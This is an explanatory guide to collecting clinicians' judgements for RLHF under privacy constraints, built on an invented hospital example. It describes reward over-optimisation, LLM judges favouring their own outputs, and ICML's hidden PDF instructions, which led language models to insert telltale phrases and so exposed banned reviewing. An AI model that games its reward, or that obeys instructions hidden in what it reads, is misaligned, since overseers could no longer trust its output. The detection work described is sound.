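# Capturing expert judgements as reusable training signals while protecting sensitive information

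## How an expert's judgement becomes a training signal

A large language model is a program that takes some text (the prompt) and writes a continuation of it (the output). Companies that build these models pay people to judge the outputs, and judging outputs about medicine, law or chemistry usually requires specialists. The companies turn these judgements into a training signal, meaning anything derived from judgements that a training process can use to determine which outputs are better. Specialists have little time, so developers want to reuse each judgement many times. Specialists also often need to read confidential documents before they can judge anything, and whatever the training produces can retain parts of those documents.

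The example used throughout is invented, as are its figures. A hospital group wants a model that drafts replies to patients' messages. It has 2,000 patient messages to work with and 12 clinicians who will give a total of 600 hours, and its rules forbid patient records from leaving the hospital. That comes to 50 hours per clinician, or 18 minutes per message if only one clinician looks at each, including the time to open the patient's record. The group needs a signal good enough to improve the drafts, and no information about the patients may leak in the process.

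### From one message to a trained model

Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner writes to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Her message and medical record are the source material, meaning the documents, records or conversations an expert reads to make a judgement. The model being trained, called the policy, drafts two replies. The first says she can take ibuprofen with food. The second warns that taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding, suggests paracetamol and asks whether she has noticed any bruising. A clinician reads the record, picks the second reply and comments, "Right, and her kidney function dropped in March, which is another reason to avoid ibuprofen."

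The hospital's database now holds a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for one prompt and a record of which one the expert judged better. The database also stores a provenance record with the pair, showing who made the judgement, which version of the drafts they judged, and under which instructions and permissions.

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to change a model based on that entry. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that received higher rewards. The rules of a board game determine the reward, but no such rules exist for a reply to a patient, so developers derive the reward from people's judgements. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

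Clinicians don't have time to score every draft the policy writes during training, so something else has to score the drafts in their place. If the training process draws eight drafts per message, a single pass over the 2,000 messages yields 16,000 drafts. At three minutes each, the clinicians would need 800 hours to read them, and training may well take many passes.

A reward model is one such stand-in: a model trained on stored judgements to score new outputs. After enough preference pairs it should give the bleeding-risk draft a higher number than the go-ahead draft, and should also give sensible numbers to drafts that no clinician has ever read. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, compares its role to that of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, with the difference that developers learn this environment from human preferences instead of finding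 it fixed. (A later section gives the formula that turns comparisons into scores.)

The other common stand-in is a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring an output. For the ibuprofen message, the clinicians might give 5 points for warning against ibuprofen, 3 for asking about signs of bleeding, and 2 for naming a safer painkiller. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to apply a rubric or instruction to an output, then scores a draft on each criterion. A draft that warns and asks but names no safer painkiller gets 8 out of 10. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as the sum of each criterion's score times its weight. It describes legibility as the main attraction of rubrics, since anyone can see from a rubric why a draft lost two points, whereas a reward model gives only a number.

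From here the loop runs without clinicians. The policy writes drafts, the stand-in scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring drafts more likely. In Shan and Shao's formulation, the algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL. KL measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the policy as it was before this training, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the stand-in is most reliable on drafts that resemble the ones the experts saw, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference model will produce bad drafts that score well. Over-optimisation is the point in training where the stand-in reward keeps rising while the experts' own rating falls.

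Some developers don't train a separate scorer. They use direct preference optimisation, a method Shan and Shao also cover, to update the policy directly from preference pairs. This is simpler, but it leaves no scorer to reuse.

### Why some tasks need experts at all

Much training needs no human judge. A program can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run a piece of code against its tests, and the result is the reward. Developers can sometimes create preference pairs without a human judge too. Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only. The developer samples one answer with that instruction and one without it, and code confirms which answer complies.

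Code could check a few things about the hospital's drafts too, such as their length or whether they include the clinic's phone number, but not whether "wait and see" was safe advice for this patient. A layperson couldn't judge that either, and might well prefer the go-ahead draft because it is shorter and friendlier. Only someone who knows what blood thinners do and has looked at the patient's record can judge which draft is safe.

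Expert feedback is practical, to the extent that it is, because judging takes less effort than writing. Lambert argues that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. A clinician could already write the reply, so judging mostly saves time. The saving is probably smaller than in Lambert's examples, which include two short poems about a goldfish, because the clinician also has to read the medical record, and that may take longer than reading both drafts.

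### What "reusable" could mean

A developer who calls expert judgements reusable could mean any of three things, and a judgement can be reusable in one sense but not in another.

The least ambitious claim is that the judgements also apply to new outputs from the same model. Any reward model or rubric has to meet this standard, because it is used to score unseen drafts. This is difficult because the drafts change as training proceeds. The clinicians compared drafts from the week-one policy. By week six, the policy may have stopped recommending ibuprofen to anyone and started giving patients far too many warnings, which no preference pair covers. Shan and Shao describe a family of methods that revise the criteria as the policy's outputs shift. They also warn that when the rubric and policy change together, they can form a feedback loop in which the criteria drift away from what the experts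 meant.

Judgements are harder to reuse for a later model. Next year the hospital will presumably want to use its 600 hours of judgements to train a newer, better model. But the stored pairs compare drafts from the old model, and if the new one never makes the ibuprofen mistake, it will learn little from a pair that corrects it. Lambert also notes that preferences drift both during and after labelling, and he flags this as a problem for collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly. In medicine, some of this drift is legitimate, because guidelines change and a verdict that was correct last year can become wrong.

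The most ambitious claim is that judgements can be reused for a different task, for example that judgements about replies to patients could help to train a model that writes discharge summaries. Some of what the clinicians rewarded, such as plain language and no invented facts, would seem to carry over, and some plainly would not. Shan and Shao distinguish a constitution, which is a set of principles that applies to every input, from a rubric in the narrow sense, which fits one prompt or one domain. "Warns against ibuprofen" is useless outside its own message, while "Doesn't state what the record doesn't support" might apply much more widely, though Shan and Shao count the transfer of global principles across inputs as an assumption that such methods make. Lambert leaves open the related question of whether labels collected in a workplace setting transfer to the people who end up using the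 model.

### Who can be harmed, and where

The most obvious people to protect are those described in the source material. When a woman with a sore knee tells her doctor about her medication, she isn't agreeing to tell a software company. Her record may also include information about her husband.

A leak can also harm the owners of the material. The hospital group is responsible for its records and would suffer from a leak even if no patient ever noticed. In business, the material itself can be worth a great deal. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reports that micro1, a supplier of training data, plans to spend $1bn on companies' data within 12 months. Dina (2026), in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*, describes a smaller firm that sells real company records to AI laboratories. A company that sells its records has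 agreed to the sale, but the customers and employees who appear in them may not have.

Recording experts' judgements exposes the experts themselves. Fifty hours of verdicts from one clinician are a detailed sample of how she practises, including the cases she got wrong, and might interest an employer or a plaintiff's lawyer. The brokers that place experts with AI developers collect much more information about them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that applicants sit a video assessment in which an AI avatar analyses their speech patterns as well as their answers, and that some who pass describe algorithmic surveillance on the job. One interviewee withheld her real name because of the confidentiality clauses in her contract. A breach in March 2026 at Mercor, one of the largest brokers, potentially exposed contractors' personal data.

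The developer also has information to protect. Lambert describes how the buyer and vendor of human data agree on detailed labelling instructions, which outsiders normally never see. OpenAI published one such set for its InstructGPT model in 2022 and later deleted it. Like a rubric, these instructions show what the developer is trying to make its model do. This hardly matters to the hospital, but it could matter more than the data to a company whose advantage lies in its training methods.

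Expert feedback can put the public at risk when the knowledge itself is hazardous. If a virologist corrects a model's wrong account of how to make a pathogen more transmissible, the dangerous information is her correction, which is recorded in the comment field.

These disclosures can happen at different points on the path:

| Point on the path | What exists there | Who it can expose |
|---|---|---|
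| Source material on the expert's screen | Messages, records, company files | People described, owners |
| The policy's outputs | Drafts that may repeat details from the prompt | People described, owners; the public, if a draft contains hazardous knowledge |
| The judgement | Verdicts, written comments, working times | Experts, people described, owners; the public, through corrections |
| The stored record | All of the above in one place, with names and instructions | All five parties |
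| Reward model or rubric | A scorer fitted to the judgements, or a list of criteria | The developer; people described and owners, if details remain in it |
| The trained policy | A model that outsiders may be able to question | People described, owners, the public |

The clinician's comment about the kidney function shows how the hospital's two demands conflict. It is a better signal than a bare "second draft" because it gives a reason that a rubric could use. But it also contains a fact from a confidential record, in a field that whoever cleans the data might overlook. Removing the patient's name from her original message would leave that fact in place. Keeping the database inside the hospital is also not enough if the trained policy later goes elsewhere, so some developers use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what they release.

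### The market for expert judgement in late 2026

Expert feedback is now a large business, though its size is hard to determine. The closest thing to an estimate of the whole market comes from an interested party, micro1's chief executive, who in late 2025 put it at $10–15 billion and predicted nearly $100 billion within two years (TechCrunch, *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*).

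Reporting on single companies is more reliable. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, according to financial documents behind The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products build. In November investors valued the company at $20 billion, about double the figure of October 2025, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). That same day its chief executive claimed annualised revenue of $3 billion, as reported in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). The $3 billion is one month's gross sales of $250 million multiplied by twelve, and most of it goes to contractors,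 who reportedly receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

Among Mercor's competitors, Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, grosses nearly $1 billion a year, according to The Information. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, put micro1's figure at $500 million. Adding Mercor's claim brings the total for the three firms to about $4.5 billion a year, though the figures date from different months and rest partly on the companies' own word. Inc. Russia also reports that micro1 can sell some of its data to several customers at once, at gross margins of 80–90%. This commercial reuse shows that buyers will pay for data that is also sold to others, but it doesn't show that such data improves their models.

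Pay for specialists has risen accordingly. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which draws on Bloomberg. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor advertises $110–250 an hour for physicians and that its chief executive says demand is three to four times what he can supply. The sociologist Antonio Casilli doubts that the shift to experts is as big as it looks. In Báo Mới's *Doanh nghiệp AI chi tiền mua chất xám của bác sĩ*, a Vietnamese summary of the Bloomberg report, he argues that highly paid specialists work on a small part of the projects and that ordinary workers in precarious conditions still do most data work. Prolific, a British platform, counts 30% of its participants as experts but doesn't disclose what share of the tasks they do,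 so its figure doesn't show whether he is right.

At Mercor's advertised rates, the hospital's 600 hours would cost between $66,000 and $150,000 in physicians' pay, before the broker's fee. A hospital group could probably afford that, but it couldn't send the work to a broker's remote physicians, because they would need to read records that aren't allowed to leave the building. It therefore has to rely on its own 12 clinicians and be careful about what it asks them.

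## Choosing what to ask experts for and how to record it

The clinician who read the ibuprofen message chose one of two drafts and added a remark about the patient's kidneys. She could instead have scored each draft out of ten, rewritten the better one, or listed what any good reply to this message must contain. These forms of judgement take different amounts of time and teach a model different things. The hospital has to choose among them before it spends any of its 600 hours, because it can't later recover reasons that clinicians didn't write down.

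### Five forms of judgement

A pairwise choice requires the least from the expert. A clinician reads two drafts and picks the better one without having to decide whether it deserves a 7 or an 8. Strict and lenient clinicians can also agree on which draft is better even if they would score it differently. But a pairwise choice doesn't let a clinician record that both drafts are poor, or that one of them is dangerous.

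A record of only which piece of work an expert preferred doesn't show how much worse the other was, or whether another expert would disagree. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) examined both questions in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. They took cases in which an expert had preferred a human professional's work to GPT-5's, and asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" (about 3% were catastrophic), and in 23% the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better.

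A graded scale records roughly how much better one draft is than the other. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from the early days of Anthropic's Claude models, which has no midpoint, so the rater has to favour one answer. Without a tie option, a clinician who finds two drafts equally good has to pick one at random, which adds noise to the data. But a tired clinician can use a tie option to avoid deciding. Lambert says that almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The grades would still help the hospital sort its pairs, for instance by sending every "much better" to a second clinician who checks whether the losing draft was unsafe.

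A numerical score rates one draft on its own. The hospital needs scores to know whether the drafts are good enough to send, because comparisons only show which drafts are better than others. But one clinician may give a 6 to a draft that another would give an 8, and the same clinician may mark more harshly after a run of good drafts. According to Lambert, developers mostly keep such ratings as supplementary data and train on comparisons. The easiest score to give is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Clinicians could give one during their ordinary work, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation can train a model on it directly.

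Choices and scores don't record a clinician's reasons, so the hospital has to ask for written comments to learn them. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted their graders' written justifications by topic and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mainly because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. A developer could act on that finding but couldn't have learned it from win rates. Someone has to interpret the comments, though, and Patwardhan and colleagues left a case unlabelled when the explanation was unclear. Lambert calls written critiques a richer signal that is harder to collect, and says that developers don't use them much. There is some evidence, relevant to training reward models, that comments can outperform scores alone. Comments also pose a privacy risk for the hospital, because clinicians explain their judgements by citing the patient's record.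 An easier compromise is to have the clinician highlight the good and bad phrases in a draft without explaining them.

Fixing a nearly correct draft may be the quickest way to show what is wrong with it. The corrected draft gives the hospital a reply that the policy can learn to imitate, and also a preference pair, since the clinician presumably thinks her version is better. It doesn't show why she made each change. She may have deleted a sentence because it was false or because it was too long. She will probably also keep the draft's structure, even if she would never have organised a reply that way. And if the edited version wins every pair, a reward model may simply learn to recognise human editing. Corrections suit the later stages of training, when most drafts need only small repairs, but a clinician given a bad draft would do better to start again.

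Writing a rubric takes longest, but a rubric doesn't depend on any particular draft. The ibuprofen rubric can score any number of drafts, including those from next year's model. However, it can only reward or penalise what its author foresaw, and in the first week nobody may think to deduct points for needless warnings, so rubrics need checking. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in The Verge and New York Magazine, describes data companies where some people write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others use them to judge a chatbot's answers or to write an ideal one. The effort is most worthwhile for kinds of message that recur often, such as questions about painkillers from people on blood thinners.

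### What 600 hours buy

The hospital's 600 hours are 36,000 minutes. Suppose that a choice takes 6 minutes, a comment 15, and a rubric 90, including a second clinician's review. (These prices are invented, like the rest of the example.)

If the hospital uses all of its clinicians' time on choices, it gets 6,000 of them, enough for three clinicians to judge one pair of drafts for each of the 2,000 messages. It would then know where its clinicians disagree but not why. In the same time, it could instead collect 2,400 comments, enough for one on every message and a second opinion on 400. Or it could produce 400 reviewed rubrics, but these would cover only a fifth of the messages and leave no time to check whether the drafts that score well are the ones its clinicians prefer.

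All three plans also assume that the clinicians need no training, that nobody checks their work, and that nobody looks at the drafts again once the policy has changed. A more realistic plan mixes the forms and pays for these things:

| Use of time | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training, pilot and discussion | 4 hours for each clinician | 48 |
| Choices | 2,400 at 6 minutes | 240 |
| Comments | 560 at 15 minutes | 140 |
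| Reviewed rubrics | 48 at 90 minutes | 72 |
| Checks, second reviews and appeals | As needed | 40 |
| Choices between drafts from later in training | 600 at 6 minutes | 60 |
| **Total** | | **600** |

The 2,400 choices cover 1,800 messages. One clinician judges the drafts for each of 1,500 messages, and three clinicians judge the drafts for each of the other 300. For training a reward model, single verdicts on many messages are probably more useful than repeated verdicts on a few, because they cover more situations. But the hospital can only measure how often its clinicians agree if several of them judge the same pair, and 300 messages should be enough for a reasonable estimate.

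The clinicians comment on pairs that divided them and pairs in which one draft looked unsafe, because a reason would help most there. They each write four rubrics, 48 in total, for the most common kinds of message. The last 200 messages are not judged until the policy has been training for some weeks. Three clinicians then compare its new and old drafts for each message, which takes the 600 choices in the last row. If the reward model gives the new drafts higher scores but the clinicians prefer the old ones, the policy has been over-optimised against the reward model.

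One could reasonably move 50 hours from one row to another. The assumption of 6 minutes per choice is a bigger worry. The GDPval graders needed over an hour on average for each comparison, though they were judging documents that take a professional about seven hours to produce (a summary table in the same paper puts the average nearer nine and a half). A reply to a patient is much shorter than those documents, but the patient's record may not be. If each choice takes 9 minutes, 240 hours will yield 1,600 choices instead of 2,400, and the hospital should find that out in the first week.

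### Running the collection

The first step is to decide who is qualified to judge what. At Mercor, the largest of the brokers in the previous section, candidates apply and take an AI interview tailored to their field, which staff then review, according to Fortune (2026). The hospital already knows that its 12 clinicians hold licences, but not which messages each of them should judge. A paediatrician, for example, may be a poor judge of advice to a 70-year-old on blood thinners. Someone needs to sort the messages by specialty and send them to the matching clinicians.

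The next step is a pilot. If all 12 clinicians judge the same 20 pairs, it takes 24 hours of their time, half of what the hospital set aside for preparation. The hospital should expect to discard these verdicts. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data, worth around $500,000, in which the buyer discards much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. The pilot measures how long each choice takes and reveals disagreements to discuss before they spread through the data.

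The written guidance should settle those disagreements. It should specify whether a curt draft with the right warning is better than a kind one without it, whether a clinician may mark a draft down for missing something that isn't in the record, and when she should call a tie. Lambert lists as an open question whether people who label data follow their instructions or their own values, and a clinician with 20 years of practice will surely do some of both. So the guidance should invite her to say when she thinks an instruction is medically wrong. Each revision gets a version number, because the same verdict may mean something different under the old and new instructions.

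During the main collection, the clinicians shouldn't know which model or person wrote a draft, or how a colleague judged it. The software should randomise which draft appears on the left. If it always showed the newer model's draft there, and clinicians slightly favoured that side, the newer model would appear better than it is.

Two kinds of test item go into the queue unannounced. A repeated item is a pair that the clinician judged some weeks earlier, and her second verdict shows how consistent she is. A known-answer item is one on which a small panel agreed in advance, such as a draft that tells a patient to double a dose for no reason. Ten repeated items and five known-answer items per clinician come to 180 choices, which take 18 of the 40 hours the table allots to checks. A wrong answer on a known-answer item may mean that the clinician was tired, the guidance was unclear or the panel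 was mistaken, so the hospital should talk to her before it discards anything.

The remaining 22 hours go to second reviews and appeals. A second clinician, who doesn't see the first verdict, judges every pair in which somebody called a draft unsafe and a random sample of the rest. If the two disagree, the first clinician can defend her view and a third decides. The database keeps all three verdicts because the overruled clinician may have noticed something the other two missed.

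### How OpenAI collected judgements for GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to measure models, not to train them. Like the hospital, it needed specialists to judge work that only specialists can judge, but on a much larger scale, in 44 occupations across nine sectors of the US economy. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of experience in the occupation and a record of promotion and management, and the average expert had 14 years of experience. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants contributed tasks to the full set.

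The experts built each task from their own professional work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a finished document or spreadsheet. An OpenAI model first screened the tasks for problems such as missing files or work that would take only five minutes, but the experts were free to ignore its suggestions. Then a generalist confirmed that the task met the project's requirements, and someone from the same occupation checked that it was typical of their work and that a colleague could complete it from the files provided. A third reviewer worked with the expert who wrote the task until it was good enough. Each of the 1,320 tasks received at least three human reviews, and the average was five. OpenAI's researchers drew most of the reviewers from the same pool of experts, choosing people whose own tasks were consistently good.

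For a subset of 220 tasks, OpenAI arranged blind comparisons in which experts in the occupation read the request and the files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explained their ranking. OpenAI removed the models' names from the file names but did not change the style of the work, and Patwardhan and colleagues concede that graders may have recognised some models by it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The hospital would have less of this problem if both drafts came from the same policy, and more if it compared the policy's drafts with replies written by clinicians.

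Good comparisons take a lot of time. For the main results, each model attempted every task three times and three different people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At over an hour per comparison, evaluating one model could take more than three times the hospital's whole budget, unless the graders saved time by ranking several models' work together.

OpenAI therefore also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. To test it, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the model's work won, 0 if the human's won, and 0.5 for a tie. They calculated the agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. On this measure, average agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and human experts, and 70.8% among human experts.

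The five-point gap is more significant than it looks, because a grader that picked winners at random would score 50% on this measure. The automated grader beat chance by 15.7 points and the humans beat it by 20.8, so the grader had about three quarters of their advantage. It also did worse at judging capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own outputs. This is a concern for anyone who plans to train a policy with an LLM judge from the same family, because the judge would be least reliable on the drafts it has to score. The grader also couldn't reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, and OpenAI still recommends human experts.

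The hospital can copy much of this design, including the multiple rounds of review and the written justifications. But GDPval offers no guidance on handling patient records, because OpenAI left out any task that required access to personally identifiable information.

### When a chatbot writes the judgement

An expert's verdict is worth paying for only if the expert made it. An expert who has to comment on 50 pairs may be tempted to have a chatbot write the comments, and the developer would then unknowingly train its model on another model's opinions.

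The best evidence about experts comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning, where researchers review each other's papers. For 2026, the organisers had one policy that banned language models in reviewing and another that allowed some help from them. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban broke it in 795 reviews.

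To catch them, the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every paper for language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. Human readers couldn't see it. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person also checked every case. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted.

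The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but the true rate of violation was almost certainly higher. The total number of reviews includes those under the permissive policy. The trick was also public knowledge for nearly the whole review period, and it mainly catches people who give the PDF to a chatbot and paste in its output.

Studies of crowd workers, who aren't specialists, are less relevant to how often experts use AI to write their answers but more informative about how to detect it. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 paid participants about drones in mid-2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if a participant both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of the participants in the basic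 survey on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a chatbot, so both figures are estimates. None of the Prolific participants admitted to it, which suggests that asking people afterwards isn't enough.

Asking people beforehand not to use AI may work better. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to avoid it, they detected no use, although the group was small and the starting rate was only 8%. But when they blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. An organisation will probably learn more by recording pasting than by preventing it.

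Researchers often treat fast completion as a sign that a crowd worker used AI, but it may not be a reliable one. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers and 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Of those 44, 63.6% named unusually fast completion as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of 606.5 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish faster.

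Style is the other common sign, and experienced readers can be very good at spotting it. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reports that the majority vote of five frequent users was nearly perfect on 300 articles. But a clinician's comment may be two sentences long, which gives readers much less evidence. In Xu and Malkin's study, the two readers judging short survey answers passed 11 participants whom the other signals had flagged and suspected six whom those signals had not.

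Time pressure seems to make experts more tempted to use AI. 凤凰网 reports that all the data companies forbid their experts to use it, but a retail specialist described doing so when her time for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Her job was to write requests that would make a chatbot fail, so she asked ChatGPT and Copilot what would make them fail. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-written and, if it did, to make it sound more human. One story proves little, but it is a reason to base the hospital's time limits on the pilot rather than the budget.

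These methods all examine written text, but most of what the hospital collects will be choices. If a clinician asks a chatbot which draft is better and then clicks on that draft, she leaves no prose to examine. She may leave a trace when she copies the patient's message, but by then she has sent confidential material to an outside company. So the hospital has more reason to stop text from leaving the annotation screen than from entering it.

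It doesn't have to ban every tool. ICLR, another machine learning conference, let reviewers use language models in 2026 if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Similarly, a clinician who dictates her comments could declare that an approved program inside the hospital tidied the wording.

When a comment looks suspicious, the hospital should set it aside and have a colleague judge the pair again. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had seen AI-written answers. Of these, 56.8% excluded the answers, 13.6% kept them without special treatment, and 38.6% rejected the workers' submissions. Because the signs are so unreliable, some honest workers have probably lost pay through such rejections. The hospital's clinicians should be able to appeal against a suspicion, as they can against a reversed verdict.

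### What to store with each judgement

Most of the checks described so far depend on details that the hospital has to save when the clinician makes her judgement. The table shows an invented provenance record for the ibuprofen message.

| Field | Example entry | What the hospital can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement number | J-01742 | Link later corrections to it |
| Source material | Message M-0318, record extract version 2 | Reconstruct what the clinician could see |
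| Drafts | D-0318-1 and D-0318-2, from the week-one policy | Tell whose mistakes the verdict covers |
| Position on screen | Draft 2 on the left | Test for a habit of choosing one side |
| Clinician | C07, general practice | Compare clinicians without using their names |
| Guidance | Version 1.3 | Find verdicts made under old instructions |
| Type of item | Ordinary | Keep repeats and known-answer items out of training |
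| Verdict | Draft 2 much better; draft 1 unsafe | Train on it |
| Comment | "Right, and her kidney function dropped in March, which is another reason to avoid ibuprofen." Marked as containing patient information | Write a rubric from it, after cleaning |
| Date and time spent | 12 May 2026, 14 minutes | Correct the budget |
| AI help | None declared; no pasted text | Set doubtful comments aside |
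| Second review | C03 agreed; no appeal | Give the verdict more weight |
| Permission | Training inside the hospital only; delete by 31 May 2031 | Refuse other uses |
| Recheck | When advice on painkillers and blood thinners changes | Retire verdicts that have gone out of date |

Projects probably skip the last two fields most often, because these fields contribute nothing to the first round of training. The hospital needs them later, when it wants to use the judgements for a newer model, or when a patient withdraws permission and somebody has to find everything that came from her record. It can't work out afterwards what people agreed to if nobody recorded it.

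A full record exposes both the patient and the clinician, so the hospital should store the list that links C07 to a name separately. It can also leave the comment out of the copy for the model's trainers until somebody has cleaned the text.

### Software that can run inside the hospital

Clinicians need a program that shows them the drafts and saves their verdicts, and the hospital's rules mean that this program has to run on its own machines. Label Studio is a widely used one with a free, open-source version. Its maker sets out the differences between the editions in HumanSignal's *Compare Label Studio Editions*:

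| | Community (free) | Starter Cloud | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can run on the hospital's machines | Yes | No | Yes |
| Screens adapted to different judgements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate roles for annotators, reviewers and managers | No | Yes | Yes |
| A set number of experts per item | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assigned second reviewers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Log of who did what | No | No | Yes |
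| Export in common formats | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the free edition, the hospital can build screens for choices, scores and comments from a library of components and export the results as JSON, a standard text format that most training software can read. But this edition lacks most of what confidential work requires. Another HumanSignal product page also shows no roles, single sign-on or activity log in the free edition. Starter Cloud has roles but would move the records outside the hospital. The Enterprise edition has all of these features and, according to Label Studio, can run on a network with no outside connection.

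If the hospital can't afford Enterprise, it could put its own login system in front of the free edition and keep its own log. HumanSignal includes webhooks (automatic messages sent to another program when something happens) in every edition, and these could record each saved verdict. They might not record that somebody opened a patient's record and saved nothing, which is what an investigator would most want to know after a leak. Every edition can also show a model's suggested answer before the expert starts, but the hospital should leave that feature off because a clinician who has seen the suggestion no longer judges independently.

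Argilla, Prodigy and INCEpTION are other annotation programs that an organisation can install on its own machines. The hospital should compare them on the same points: the kinds of judgement they can record, their access roles, their audit log and their export formats. It could check most of this in an afternoon by running a trial with a few made-up patients. For example, one clinician could try to open a message assigned to another, and the administrator could then check whether the attempt is in the log.

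## Preparing sensitive material before experts see it

The hospital now has an annotation program, but it can't load the 2,000 messages yet. Patients wrote them to get medical advice, and training a model is a different purpose. The hospital first needs to know what the law lets it do with them. Then it has to remove details that could identify a patient while keeping what a clinician needs to judge a draft.

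### What the law permits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of the messages only if they are personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to train a model on personal data. Health data requires a further ground, such as explicit consent or a law that permits research. Unless patients agree to the new purpose, the organisation usually also has to show that training is compatible with its original reason for collecting the data. None of these rules apply to anonymous data, so developers have a strong incentive to classify their data as anonymous.

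Replacing names with codes doesn't make data anonymous for everyone. Suppose a hospital changes the name of the patient with the sore knee from Maria Kowalska to P-0318 and keeps a list that links the two. It has pseudonymised her message but can still identify her. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether an outside company that receives such data without the list can treat it as anonymous. The case involved the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The Board had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and sent some of the comments, under codes, to the consultancy Deloitte.

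The court's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), explains that pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in all cases, because the codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The Board still had to tell the commenters who would receive their data, because that duty depends on whether the Board could identify them when it collected their comments, not on whether Deloitte could. The court set aside the earlier judgment and sent the dispute back to the lower court (*Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). A hospital that plans to send coded messages to an AI company should therefore expect to tell its patients, even if the company could never work out who they are.

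The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applies the ruling. Under the draft, a company that processes data on a hospital's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from the hospital's perspective. The messages are therefore personal data for a company hired to train the model on the hospital's instructions, whether or not it has the list. An independent research institute that decides for itself how to use the hospital's extracts can judge from its own perspective, unless it is likely to pass the data to someone who can identify the patients. A contractual promise not to identify anyone can support technical protections, but the EDPB doesn't treat it as equal to a legal prohibition. The draft is open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes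 draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

The hospital in the example wants to train the model itself and will keep the original records, so it can always match a message to its patient. The messages therefore remain personal data while the hospital holds them, and it needs a legal ground to use them however well it redacts them. Redaction still reduces the harm if the messages leak.

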